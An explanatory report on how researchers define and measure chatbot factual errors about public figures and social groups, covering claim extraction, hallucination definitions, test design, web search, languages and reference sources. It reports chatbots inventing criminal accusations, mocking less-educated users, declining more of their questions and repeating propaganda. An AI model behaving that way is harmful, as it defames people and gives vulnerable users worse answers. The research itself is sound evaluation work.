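# How accurate chatbots are about social groups and public figures, and how their errors are measured

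## What counts as a factual error about a person or a social group?

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about other people, for example whether a minister has a criminal record, how large a religious minority is, or why one ethnic group earns less than another. Researchers who study factual accuracy test whether the answers are true, which is a narrower question than whether they are polite, fair or useful. Before researchers can count errors, they have to decide what counts as one.

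These errors can do harm. In August 2024 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Copilot falsely stated that Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had reported on child abuse trials, had confessed in court to child abuse. Magnussen and Böhme report in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* that the remedy was a filter that stopped the chatbot from using his name at all, which may also hide his work from readers and employers. European data protection law lists accuracy among its principles for handling personal data. False statements about whole groups don't name individuals, but they can feed prejudice and end up in arguments over immigration or policing.

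### Where an answer comes from

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, in which nothing marks which statements are true. The model learns whatever patterns help it predict. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts spelling with birthdays. Spelling follows consistent patterns, so spelling mistakes disappear as models grow. Because birthdays follow no pattern, the model can do little more than guess a date that seldom appears in the training text. When the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of their co-author Adam Tauman Kalai, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

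Later training teaches the model to answer questions and, with partial success, to abstain when it lacks the answer, either by declining or by admitting ignorance. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how this works inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. It describes an internal circuit that is on by default and leads the model to decline. A famous name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates other features that switch the circuit off, and the model answers. When asked about an unknown "Michael Batkin", the model declined until the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer. It then stated that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. If other models work similarly, the people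 at greatest risk would be those whose names appear in many texts that say little about their lives, such as a backbench politician mentioned mainly in lists and headlines.

Many chatbots can also search the web. Software fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input before it answers. This helps with recent events, but an answer can now be wrong because the page is wrong or because the model misreports a correct page. Magnussen and Böhme want tests to concentrate on the second kind of error, because nobody can expect a model to correct a false source when it has never had access to the true one. That focus is sensible for an engineer who wants to repair the model, but both kinds of error misinform someone who only wants to know whether a senator has a conviction.

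### Claims, and one answer taken apart

A *claim* is one statement in an answer that someone can check on its own and find true or false. A *personal claim* is about a named individual. A *group claim* is about a social group as a whole, and may be a rate, a ranking, a historical fact or a generalisation. A *reference source* is the document, dataset or expert that someone uses to check a claim.

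Much of what a chatbot writes is not a factual claim. *AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024) defines factual claims for political speeches, where fact and opinion often share a sentence. It counts a statement as verifiable if it is specific enough to guide a fact-checker to evidence. "MIT is a good university" gives a fact-checker little to look for unless it cites a particular ranking. A false statement about a COVID cure can still be checked if it begins with "I believe". Even with these definitions, agreement between two coders (people who classify statements by written rules) was 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Most of their disagreements were about whether a sentence was verifiable.

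Automated methods make much the same distinction between what can and can't be checked. *VERISCORE* (2024) leaves out advice, fiction and subjective opinion. The criteria in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) also exclude speculation about the future, unless the forecast states the condition it depends on. When a sentence mixes checkable and uncheckable content, the method in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) rewrites it to keep only the checkable part.

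An invented example shows how this works. Ilka Torvan is a politician from her country's Velian minority (neither exists), and a chatbot describes her like this:

> Ilka Torvan, born in 1979, was the first Velian woman in her country's parliament. She chairs its housing committee. In 2016 a court convicted her of tax fraud, and her colleagues have privately distrusted her ever since. She is an inspiring speaker. Velians make up 12 percent of the country's population.

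Suppose parliamentary records confirm the first sentence and show that she left the committee last spring. Court records show that she was a witness in the 2016 trial, and the latest census puts Velians at 4 percent.

| Content | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1979 | Personal claim | True |
| First Velian woman in parliament | Personal claim | True |
| Chairs the housing committee | Personal claim | Outdated |
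| Convicted of tax fraud in 2016 | Personal claim | False |
| Colleagues privately distrust her | Statement about private thoughts | Uncheckable |
| Inspiring speaker | Judgement | Opinion |
| Velians are 12 percent of the population | Group claim | False |

The third sentence combines a false claim with one that can't be checked, so a checker who had to give each sentence a single verdict could not sensibly judge it.

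The committee post is difficult to classify for a different reason, because the claim was true when it was written but is false today. Magnussen and Böhme give a real example, a text that said Nicola Sturgeon launched an independence campaign as Scotland's first minister in December 2024, nearly two years after she resigned. A test that scores answers as of the day of the question has to mark such a claim false, but the separate label is still worth keeping because it records the likely cause of the error.

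In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) class a claim as true, false or unknown, and use "unknown" only for claims that the reference source cannot settle. Whether a claim counts as true, false or uncheckable therefore depends on the available evidence as well as on the wording. If Torvan's country took a census that did not ask about ethnicity, and nobody else had counted, the 12 percent figure in the same answer would be uncheckable rather than false. Claims about groups are especially likely to be uncheckable, since somebody has to have collected data on the group.

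### Offensive, one-sided or unequal answers

Offensive wording need not contain a false claim. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) includes replies in which Claude 3 Opus mocked users whose biographies described them as poorly educated. One reply contained the words "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words", which are insulting but make no factual claim to check. A polite reply can also be wrong, as with the invented census figure for the Velians. A stereotype can be judged for accuracy once it is stated as a claim, but generics (generalisations with no stated quantity, such as "immigrants work low-wage jobs") are still hard to check.

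Models can rank differently on faithfulness, warmth and stereotyping, so a rating on one scale can't stand in for the others. For *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), psychologists rated summaries of people's life stories by three small models. Llama-8B wrote the most faithful summaries, Llama-3B portrayed people most warmly, and Qwen-7B used the most gender stereotypes.

An uneven choice of true facts is harder to separate from error. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes *inclusion bias*, where a summary systematically leaves some groups out, from *hallucination bias*, where it distorts what they said. Only hallucination bias produces a false claim. *ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a Qwen model asked about the causes of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. One answer stressed that Arab leaders rejected the United Nations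 partition plan, and another stressed that Jewish and Arab national movements both sought self-determination in the same territory. Both statements are accurate, but each would leave a reader with a different idea of who was responsible.

Leaving something out can be worse than slanting it. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) describes a user with an attached garage who asks where to put a generator out of the rain and gets the reply "Under an eave or awning." The reply omits the carbon monoxide warning, but a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. Similarly, "prosecutors charged her with fraud" is true of someone whom a jury later acquitted, but omits the acquittal. Magnussen and Böhme count some statements with missing context as inaccurate, such as "Eve killed Alice" when the killing took place in a video game. That seems right when the omission changes what an ordinary reader would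 take the sentence to assert, but if every difference of emphasis counted, almost no answer would be free of error.

Accuracy may also depend on the social group of the person asking, whatever the question is about. Poole-Dayan and colleagues, at MIT, placed short user biographies before 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions. On the misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B were all less accurate for users with little education or non-native English. Across the experiments, Claude declined almost 11 percent of questions from users with both traits, compared with 3.6 percent without a biography. In November 2025, Banyas and colleagues asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, using 100 different personas. For 20 of the models, answers varied more across personas than across 100 requests from a single persona.

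These results are limited as evidence about accuracy because Banyas and colleagues measured consistency without checking whether the facts were correct. Their single-persona comparison also covered only one topic, genetically modified food. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) measured consistency too, in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. They placed real users' past conversations before new questions, and Llama 3 and Qwen3 changed their answers depending on the earlier user's gender and ethnicity, in some fields on more than half of the questions. The effect also depends on how the model learns about the user. An explicit statement of identity, a name and a chat history had different effects in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026).

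The models in the MIT study are old. In 2026, Cahyono tested five newer ones by adding a line about the user to their memory, for example that the user had left school at 15 or spoke English as a second language. These lines raised the share of answers that lacked a critical piece of information by at most 8 percentage points. A stored preference for short, simple answers had a much larger effect, raising that share from 16 to 64 percent in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Cahyono counted omissions, not falsehoods, so the MIT finding stands for the models it covered.

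### The dispute over "hallucination"

Researchers usually call a chatbot's invented facts *hallucinations*, but they do not agree on what the word means. Liu and colleagues trace it to machine translation, where in 2019 it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. People working on automatic summaries then used it for anything the original document did not support, even if it was true. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, the word came to cover fluent falsehoods in general. OpenAI uses this broad sense, defining hallucinations as "plausible but false statements".

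Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, argue for a return to the narrow definition of hallucination as output that departs from the training data or from the text the user supplied. They treat *factuality*, whether a statement is true of the world, as a separate property, and argue that the two need different remedies. Training a model to decline when uncertain reduces hallucination without adding to its knowledge, while giving it up-to-date documents can make it more factual. They add that the truth about the world changes and is sometimes controversial, whereas consistency can be judged against the model's training data and input.

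On this definition, the claim that Torvan still holds her old committee post is a factual error but not a hallucination, provided that the training text still listed her as chair. The claim that she was convicted, which appears in no text, is both. If a user asked for a summary of an article about Torvan and the model added a true fact that wasn't in the article, that would be a hallucination but not a factual error.

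The narrow definition is hard to apply in practice because outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues worked around this by taking their questions from Wikipedia, assuming that advanced models have trained on it. That assumption is reasonable for well-known subjects, but less so for a local councillor or a small minority that Wikipedia covers in a few lines.

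Researchers also disagree about whether a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty counts as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that it should not, since "I am not sure" warns the reader. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 lead authors who answered their survey, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and 4 said that their own work had done so. The annotators for *HalluScore* (2026) similarly labelled hedged wrong answers as "error", but they labelled an answer as a hallucination if it relied on "many people believe".

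Kim and colleagues also sort the confident errors by rewording each question about ten times. If any version produces the right answer, the model had the knowledge but failed to use it. If none does, and no answer expresses doubt, the model probably lacks the knowledge or can't retrieve it.

Liu and colleagues try to unify the definitions. They count an answer as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to a stated reference source, with a stated rule for which source prevails when sources conflict. In their example, a model reads a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no address. This answer is a hallucination if the reference is the passage, but correct if the reference is the real world. Under this scheme, anyone who reports a hallucination rate must name the reference they used, though the scheme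 doesn't specify which reference is the right one.

All of these definitions cover the simplest case, in which a model invents something and presents it as fact. A *factual error* is any claim that the reference source contradicts, wherever the model got it. A chatbot that repeats a newspaper's libel word for word has made a factual error about the person libelled, but it has not hallucinated by Bang and colleagues' definition.

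## How are the test questions chosen and the answers collected?

A chatbot's error rate depends on what testers ask, how they ask it and how they access the chatbot, so the same chatbot can look reliable in one test and unreliable in another. To find out what a chatbot gets wrong about Ilka Torvan, the invented politician, testers could ask which committee she chairs and offer five options, ask the same question without options, or ask for a biography. They could use the phone app or the programming interface (API), with or without web search.

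### Multiple choice, short answers and open requests

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but they make chatbots look more accurate than they are in ordinary use. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they turned that day's reports from six regional BBC News services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, into 150 five-option questions. Six commercial chatbots each answered all 2,100 questions, and 88 percent of the 12,600 answers were correct. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6 percent, and GPT-5 scored 85 percent.

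On one day in April the researchers also asked the questions without the multiple-choice options. Accuracy fell from 86.9 percent to about 70 or 71 percent, depending on which of three judge models (language models that decide whether an answer is true) marked the answers. The weakest chatbot, GPT-4o-mini, lost 22 points and Gemini 3 Pro lost 11, but the ranking did not change. Options help because a model can rule some out or select a figure that it would not have produced unaided. Even with web search off, the chatbots chose correctly on 51 to 61 percent of the US and Canadian questions, where guessing would score 20 percent. Multiple choice can therefore rank chatbots, but it understates how often someone who types a question will get a wrong answer.

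Chatbots make more errors when asked for several facts at once than when asked for each one separately. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, chose 600 Wikipedia topics and five facts about each. They asked 16 small models for each fact separately, then for all five together. Nearly every model did better on the separate questions. In the combined requests, accuracy fell from 51 percent for the first fact to 30 percent for the fifth. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that the share of true claims also fell gradually as answers grew longer. A test that asks for a two-page biography will therefore probably find a higher error rate than one that asks for two sentences.

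An open request also lets the model choose what to cover. A biography of Torvan might never mention the tax fraud trial, even if the same model would wrongly say she was convicted when asked about it directly. Testing how a chatbot handles a particular claim therefore takes a direct question, whereas open requests show which false claims it makes without being asked about them.

### Where the questions come from

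Some testers write questions about claims they already know to be false. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, builds its tests from its catalogue of false claims spreading online. Its error rates describe how chatbots handle rumours, so they are likely to be higher than the rates for everyday questions. When NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Google called the questions "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. That is a good reason not to treat the result as a general error rate. But false rumours can seriously harm a politician or a minority, and a random sample of everyday questions would contain few of them.

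Other testers build questions from documents, which gives them an answer key but leaves out people and groups that the documents do not cover. To avoid favouring famous subjects, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues took half of their topics from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed, but a local councillor without a page still could not appear. When a model writes the questions, it may also answer them more accurately because they are in its own phrasing. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions for the BBC audit and came first, 0.6 points ahead of Grok 4, though Suzgun and colleagues advise against reading much into so small a lead.

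Questions from real users are closer to what chatbots receive. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used 50 patients' questions from an online medical consultation service, and a test of answers about minority groups used 825 questions from the website Quora. But such questions seldom have a single short answer, so testers need experts or detailed rules to mark the replies.

### Neutral, leading and malicious wording

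NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* uses three prompts for each false claim. A neutral prompt asks about the claim without suggesting an answer. A leading prompt assumes that the claim is true and asks for more detail, as in "How long was Ilka Torvan's sentence for tax fraud?" A malicious prompt is written to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes by getting around its safeguards. Ten claims therefore make 30 prompts for each chatbot. Analysts class every reply as a debunk, a non-response (an abstention) or misinformation. A reply that repeats the false claim and merely urges caution counts as misinformation.

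In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends the leading and malicious prompts on the ground that some real users have assumptions and agendas. That justifies testing them, but malicious prompts measure whether a chatbot follows harmful instructions rather than how accurate it is. Writing a fake news story on demand is only weak evidence that a chatbot would misinform someone who asked an honest question. An average over all three prompt styles combines these two kinds of failure.

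Users also ask leading questions by accident, when they misremember a name or confuse two events. Suzgun and colleagues imitated such mistakes by changing one detail in questions about US and Canadian news. One question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article behind the question gave a figure of 53 percent but attributed it to the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that chose 53 percent therefore accepted the false attribution.

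Four models that had scored between 88 and 96 percent on ordinary questions scored between 19 and 70 percent on versions altered to include a false premise. GPT-5 scored lowest, at 19 percent, when guessing would produce 17 percent, and it accepted the false premise 64 percent of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78 percent of the false premises but answered only 46 percent of the questions correctly, so spotting the mistake did not guarantee a correct answer. The test was small, with 100 questions per model, all in English.

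Chatbots did much better on a leading question from the NPR test. Russia had shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and pro-Russian accounts blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots rejected the premise. They may have done better because a chatbot with web search can find corrections of a well-known propaganda story, but not of a mistake a researcher has just invented. The two tests were also run five months apart on different models.

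### Consumer app or developer interface

Many researchers access chatbots through a developer interface (API), which lets a program send thousands of questions. This method bypasses the app the public uses and its hidden instructions, memory and other settings.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, used developer interfaces for a trial that began in February 2026. Shortly before publishing each fact check, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. In the first five months they identified 39 major errors, many of them about pictures and videos. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok accepted AI-generated videos of large crowds of Muslims praying in London streets as real. Grok also falsely claimed that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had said that the UK had "lost its moral compass". Full Fact published the number of errors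 but not the number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate.

OpenAI objected that the developer interface does not reproduce the usual ChatGPT experience, and that Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images. Google said the trial had used outdated Gemini models through a channel most people never use. It also said the chatbot consistently debunked the claims when the company retested them on the Gemini website.

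OpenAI's point about links matters for the image questions, because a model that cannot open a post may have to guess what it shows. Google's objection is weaker, because one of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was from the company's newest generation at the time and also made errors. Google also ran its retest after Full Fact had published its corrections, which a chatbot with web search could find.

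Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared the two routes directly. Between March and May 2026 they sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the app and the developer interface, five times each. Across nine tests, answers from the developer interface were on average 3.4 percentage points *more* accurate. Two of the tests bear on people and facts:

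| Test | Developer interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, on stereotypes about social groups | 93.3% correct | 91.1% correct |
| AA-Omniscience, on knowledge across many fields | 49.9% correct | 46.0% correct |

Some systems differed from the average. Gemini 3 Flash in its fast mode scored almost 10 points lower on the knowledge test in the app, while GPT 5.3 Instant did slightly better on BBQ there. Companies do not reveal exactly which model runs in an app, so some of the gap may come from different models. Wang and colleagues also switched off web search where they could, so their results cannot show whether the ordinary apps would have avoided the errors Full Fact found. But the results do not support the idea that consumer apps are generally more accurate.

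### Web search and language

For recent events, web search affects accuracy much more than the interface does. When Suzgun and colleagues switched search off for the US and Canadian questions, accuracy dropped by 31 to 46 percentage points.

Search failures also caused most of the remaining errors. Three judge models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers in the BBC audit by cause. In 38.8 percent of them, the chatbot had failed to find relevant or sufficient material, and in another 32.7 percent it had found a related source with different details. It had misread a correct source in only 3.3 percent.

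The audit may have marked some correct answers wrong because they were based on a different source. A BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7 percent of the world's merchant mariners, while English-language shipping reports gave 10 to 12 percent. When a chatbot answered 10 percent, the audit marked it wrong because the answer disagreed with the article, although the two figures may come from different years or definitions.

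That example is in Hindi, the language in which every chatbot did worst. Average accuracy was 79.3 percent in Hindi and between 88.9 and 91.3 percent in the other five languages. Without GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, the error rate was about 16 percent in Hindi and 5 to 8 percent in the others, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). The models wrote fluent Hindi, but their answers to Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The test may exaggerate the gap because BBC Hindi carried more local, transport and education news, on which chatbots were less accurate in every language. The researchers also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English pages.

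Local sources can mislead chatbots as well. For *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (2026), Lin and Blachez of NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that favoured China. With neutral and leading prompts, the chatbots repeated the claims 24 percent of the time in English and 33 percent in Mandarin, where Chinese state media supply much of the available coverage. Comparisons between individual chatbots rest on only 20 answers per chatbot in each language. Meta's rate rose from 10 percent in English to 25 percent in Mandarin, proportionally the largest increase in the test, but that is a change from two false answers to five.

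A chatbot can repeat false claims more often in English than in another language. In *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* (2025), Desmarais reports that the French newspaper *Les Echos* tested Le Chat, made by the French company Mistral, on false claims about France, President Emmanuel Macron and his wife Brigitte. Le Chat repeated the claims 58 percent of the time in English and 31 percent in French.

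### Repeats and dates

A chatbot may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, two attempts at the same question in an app were both right or both wrong 94.8 percent of the time. Agreement was lower on the difficult knowledge test, where Gemini 3 Flash in its thinking mode gave one right and one wrong answer in almost a fifth of paired attempts. A chatbot's sources can vary more than its answers. Pu and colleagues asked each patient's question three times with search on, and on average 17 to 18 percent of the web pages cited in any two replies were the same. The overlap between the app and the developer interface was 10.9 percent. The medical content of the replies varied much less. Someone who checks a chatbot's claim about a politician by asking again may therefore get the same answer from a different set of pages.

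The date when answers are collected matters because corrections take time to appear in them. Full Fact repeated its questions after publishing its articles, and some chatbots then answered correctly and cited the articles. Others did not improve. Grok withdrew the invented Mamdani quotation but then wrongly claimed that he was not the mayor of New York.

### NewsGuard's rising error rate and NPR's better results

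The best-known trend in this field comes from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18 percent in August 2024 to 35 percent in August 2025. Over the same period abstentions disappeared. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives figures for the month before:

| Month | False | Abstained | Debunked |
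|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

If chatbots stop abstaining, their rate of false answers could rise even if they know as much as before. In August 2024 they answered 69 percent of the prompts, and about 26 percent of those answers were false. If they had answered the remaining prompts equally well, the overall rate would have been 26 percent instead of 18. The prompts on which they abstained were probably harder than average, which would raise the rate further. The share of prompts they debunked also rose, from 51 to 65 percent, so users received more correct answers as well as more false ones.

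Web search may explain some of the rest, because the first pages about a new rumour may all come from the people spreading it. The August 2025 test included a claim that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The claim came from a fabricated news report with AI-generated audio. Desmarais reports that six chatbots repeated it as fact, and that several gave links to a Russian network of false news sites.

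These explanations do not fit the July figures well. By then the chatbots had almost stopped abstaining, yet only 20 percent of their replies were false. The rate jumped to 35 percent within a month, which suggests that the choice of claims matters a great deal, since each monthly test used only ten. In its *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), NewsGuard itself blamed the high rate on a surge of breaking news. The figures for single chatbots are even less stable. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Gemini's rate rose from 7 to 17 percent over the year, a change from two false replies out of 30 to five.

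In January 2026 the rate was just over 28 percent for 11 chatbots, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NPR's results, published in August 2026, look better, with six popular chatbots debunking false stories about three-quarters of the time on average. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their supporters, and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. In mid-July NewsGuard's staff typed the 30 questions into the chatbots, which had web access.

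NPR used no malicious prompts, which probably made its test easier than NewsGuard's regular one. It also covered only the six most used chatbots in the United States, leaving out the two with the highest rates of false claims in August 2025, Inflection's Pi (57 percent) and Perplexity (47 percent). NPR's test dealt only with foreign propaganda, while NewsGuard's regular tests also cover health and companies.

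NPR also marked replies differently, and in one respect more strictly, counting a reply as a debunk only if its opening, analysis and conclusion were all correct. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI wrongly attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, then wrote in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count such replies as successful, although Google argued that many of the supposed failures gave users helpful context and links.

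The test most similar to NPR's is the English half of Lin and Blachez's audit, which was published in the same month that NPR collected its answers. Like NPR's test, it used neutral and leading prompts, and 24 percent of the replies were false, close to the roughly one quarter that failed NPR's test. The apparent improvement since January may therefore be due more to the absence of malicious prompts than to better chatbots.

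## Which sources decide whether a claim is true?

NewsGuard and NPR knew the right answers before they asked their questions. A tester who requests a biography of Ilka Torvan doesn't have the answers in advance, so they need a reference source that can confirm or contradict many different claims. Every source in common use leaves out some facts and some people.

| Reference source | What it can settle | Facts it lacks | People it lacks |
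|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia and Wikidata | Dates, posts, prizes | Private life, minor events | Anyone with little press coverage |
| Official statistics | Population shares, rates, rankings | Anything nobody counted | Groups not listed on the forms |
| Fact-checkers' verdicts | Disputed public claims | Claims that attracted no attention | Most people outside national politics |
| Specialists and group members | History, medicine, customs | Questions on which they disagree | Groups that few people study |
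| The person described | Almost anything about their own life | Matters they have forgotten or want to hide | The dead, and those who decline |

### Wikipedia and Wikidata

Wikipedia is the usual reference for biographies. For *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked chatbots for biographies of 183 people and had freelancers check each claim against English Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. The researchers did not present the score as a measure of truth in general, and they assumed that Wikipedia does not contradict itself. A newer Google test also uses Wikipedia to check what models know without searching, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

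All 183 people had Wikipedia pages, but much of what users ask about does not. For *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) collected the names of people, companies, places and products from real chatbot conversations, and 52 percent of the names had no Wikipedia page. The researchers therefore checked answers against web search results. They had to drop any name for which they found no usable web page, so the least documented people were again left out.

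Wikipedia's rules for biographies require substantial coverage in several independent published sources, as *Survival of the Notable* (2024) explains, so people whom journalists and scholars overlook tend to have no page. The physicist Donna Strickland had none until she won a Nobel Prize in 2018, although both men who shared the prize already had pages. An editor had rejected an earlier draft of her page because its references did not show that she qualified.

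The gaps in coverage are large. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, analysed 6.5 million people in Wikidata, a machine-readable database of facts linked to Wikipedia. Women made up 28.7 percent of those with a recorded gender. Western Europe and North America accounted for about 53 percent of citizenship entries but have 14 percent of the world's population. The imbalance is greater for historical figures. According to *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* (2025), 77.9 percent of people born between 1100 and 1900 who have biographies in at least two languages lived in Europe or North America. Those regions had under 19 percent of the world's population in 1820.

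Some of this imbalance reflects who was able to hold office or publish, rather than the choices of Wikipedia's editors. Its direction also varies. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), an overview of Wikipedia research, reports that women and people of colour are less likely to have articles than white men of similar prominence. But *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) describes a census of biology professors at leading US universities in which women were 25 percent more likely than men to have a biography in 2024. The women's biographies also tended to be longer. Volunteers from Women in Red, a project that writes articles about women, had created 78 of the 163 women's biographies added since 2015. Still, only 9.36 percent of the women and 7.47 percent of the men had a biography, according to WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty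 Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers* (2026).

Testers can widen these gaps when they select people with complete records. For *ADAM* (2025), Cekinmez, Ghahroodi and colleagues built a reference database of about four million people. They kept only those with a recorded biography, birth date, birthplace and nationality, and at least one view of their English Wikipedia page in 2024. By Kronk's count, 64 percent of people in Wikidata have no birthplace entry and 62 percent no citizenship entry.

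### When a missing fact counts as an error

True claims about people with short Wikipedia pages may look false. *FACTSCORE* labels a claim "not supported" whether Wikipedia contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims with this label from the search-based chatbot Perplexity. A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Another seven counted as errors mainly because the page did not mention them, and three were labeling mistakes, typically because the fact was missing from the person's own page. The other seven were mostly opinions.

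A claim's absence from a page is stronger evidence against it if the page would normally include it. One chatbot answer listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the films of the actress Julia Faye. Her page doesn't mention the film and the film's page doesn't mention her, which is fairly good evidence that the claim is false. Another answer said that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities. His page mentions no donations, but many accurate biographies would leave them out.

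In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured how the length of the reference article affects the score. They used a computer to rescore biographies that people had already checked, with translated Wikipedia articles from other languages as the reference. The shorter the article, the further the new score was from the human one. Errors were larger with Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic articles than with French, Spanish or German ones. The comparison favours English because the human checkers had used English Wikipedia. Combining the articles from all the other languages almost removed the error, but this doesn't help when a person, such as a local politician, has only one article of a few lines.

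In an invented example, a chatbot makes ten claims about Torvan and ten about her prime minister, and nine in each set are true. The false claim about the prime minister is a wrong birth year, and the false claim about Torvan is the tax fraud conviction. The prime minister's long Wikipedia page covers all ten claims about him. Torvan's short page confirms four of the true claims about her and doesn't mention the other six.

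| | Prime minister | Torvan |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the page confirms | 9 | 4 |
| Claims the page contradicts | 1 | 0 |
| Claims the page does not mention | 0 | 6 |
| Real error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Error rate if unmentioned claims count as false | 10% | 60% |
| Error rate if unmentioned claims are left out | 10% | 0% |

If the tester counts claims that the sources don't mention as false, the chatbot appears six times as unreliable about Torvan as about the prime minister. Leaving those claims out makes the chatbot appear perfectly reliable about Torvan, even though it invented a criminal conviction for her.

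This makes some published results hard to interpret. In the *FACTSCORE* test, the supported share of ChatGPT's claims fell from 80 percent for the people mentioned most often in training texts to 16 percent for the rarest. Some of that drop probably comes from ChatGPT making more errors about rarely mentioned people, since Zhao and colleagues also found more errors about subjects without Wikipedia pages when they checked answers against other websites. But rarely mentioned people probably also have shorter Wikipedia pages, which can confirm fewer true claims, and the score doesn't show how much of the drop comes from each cause.

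A test that treated every unsupported claim as false would mark many claims in Wikipedia's own biographies as false. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) used a judge model to check claims from 1,485 of these biographies. In the part of the sample they report on, 19.3 percent of claims in the opening sections had no support in the rest of the article. Many of these were dates and places of birth or death. Of the main-text claims that cited a freely accessible source, 26.5 percent were not supported by it. Many of the unsupported claims may still be true, because articles also rely on books and paywalled journalism that the researchers could not check.

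### Statistics, fact-checkers and specialists

A census can establish how large the Velian minority is, which biographies cannot. For the same reason, *Fact-or-Fair*, a test of claims about groups, uses figures from US government agencies. But official figures depend on how each agency defines a group, and definitions of race and ethnicity cause the most problems. Under rules from 1997, US agencies usually asked about Hispanic origin separately from race and counted people of Middle Eastern descent as white. In 2024 the government combined the two questions, added a Middle Eastern or North African category and gave agencies several years to change their forms. Until every agency has changed its forms, the same Lebanese American may be counted as white in one federal dataset and Middle Eastern in another.

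Agencies also collect data on race differently. Census forms usually record how people describe themselves, while a police record may contain an officer's impression. A question such as "What share of people arrested are white?" can therefore have several correct answers. The fairest rule is probably to accept any figure that matches an official count for the right place and period, and to note whether the chatbot said which definition it used.

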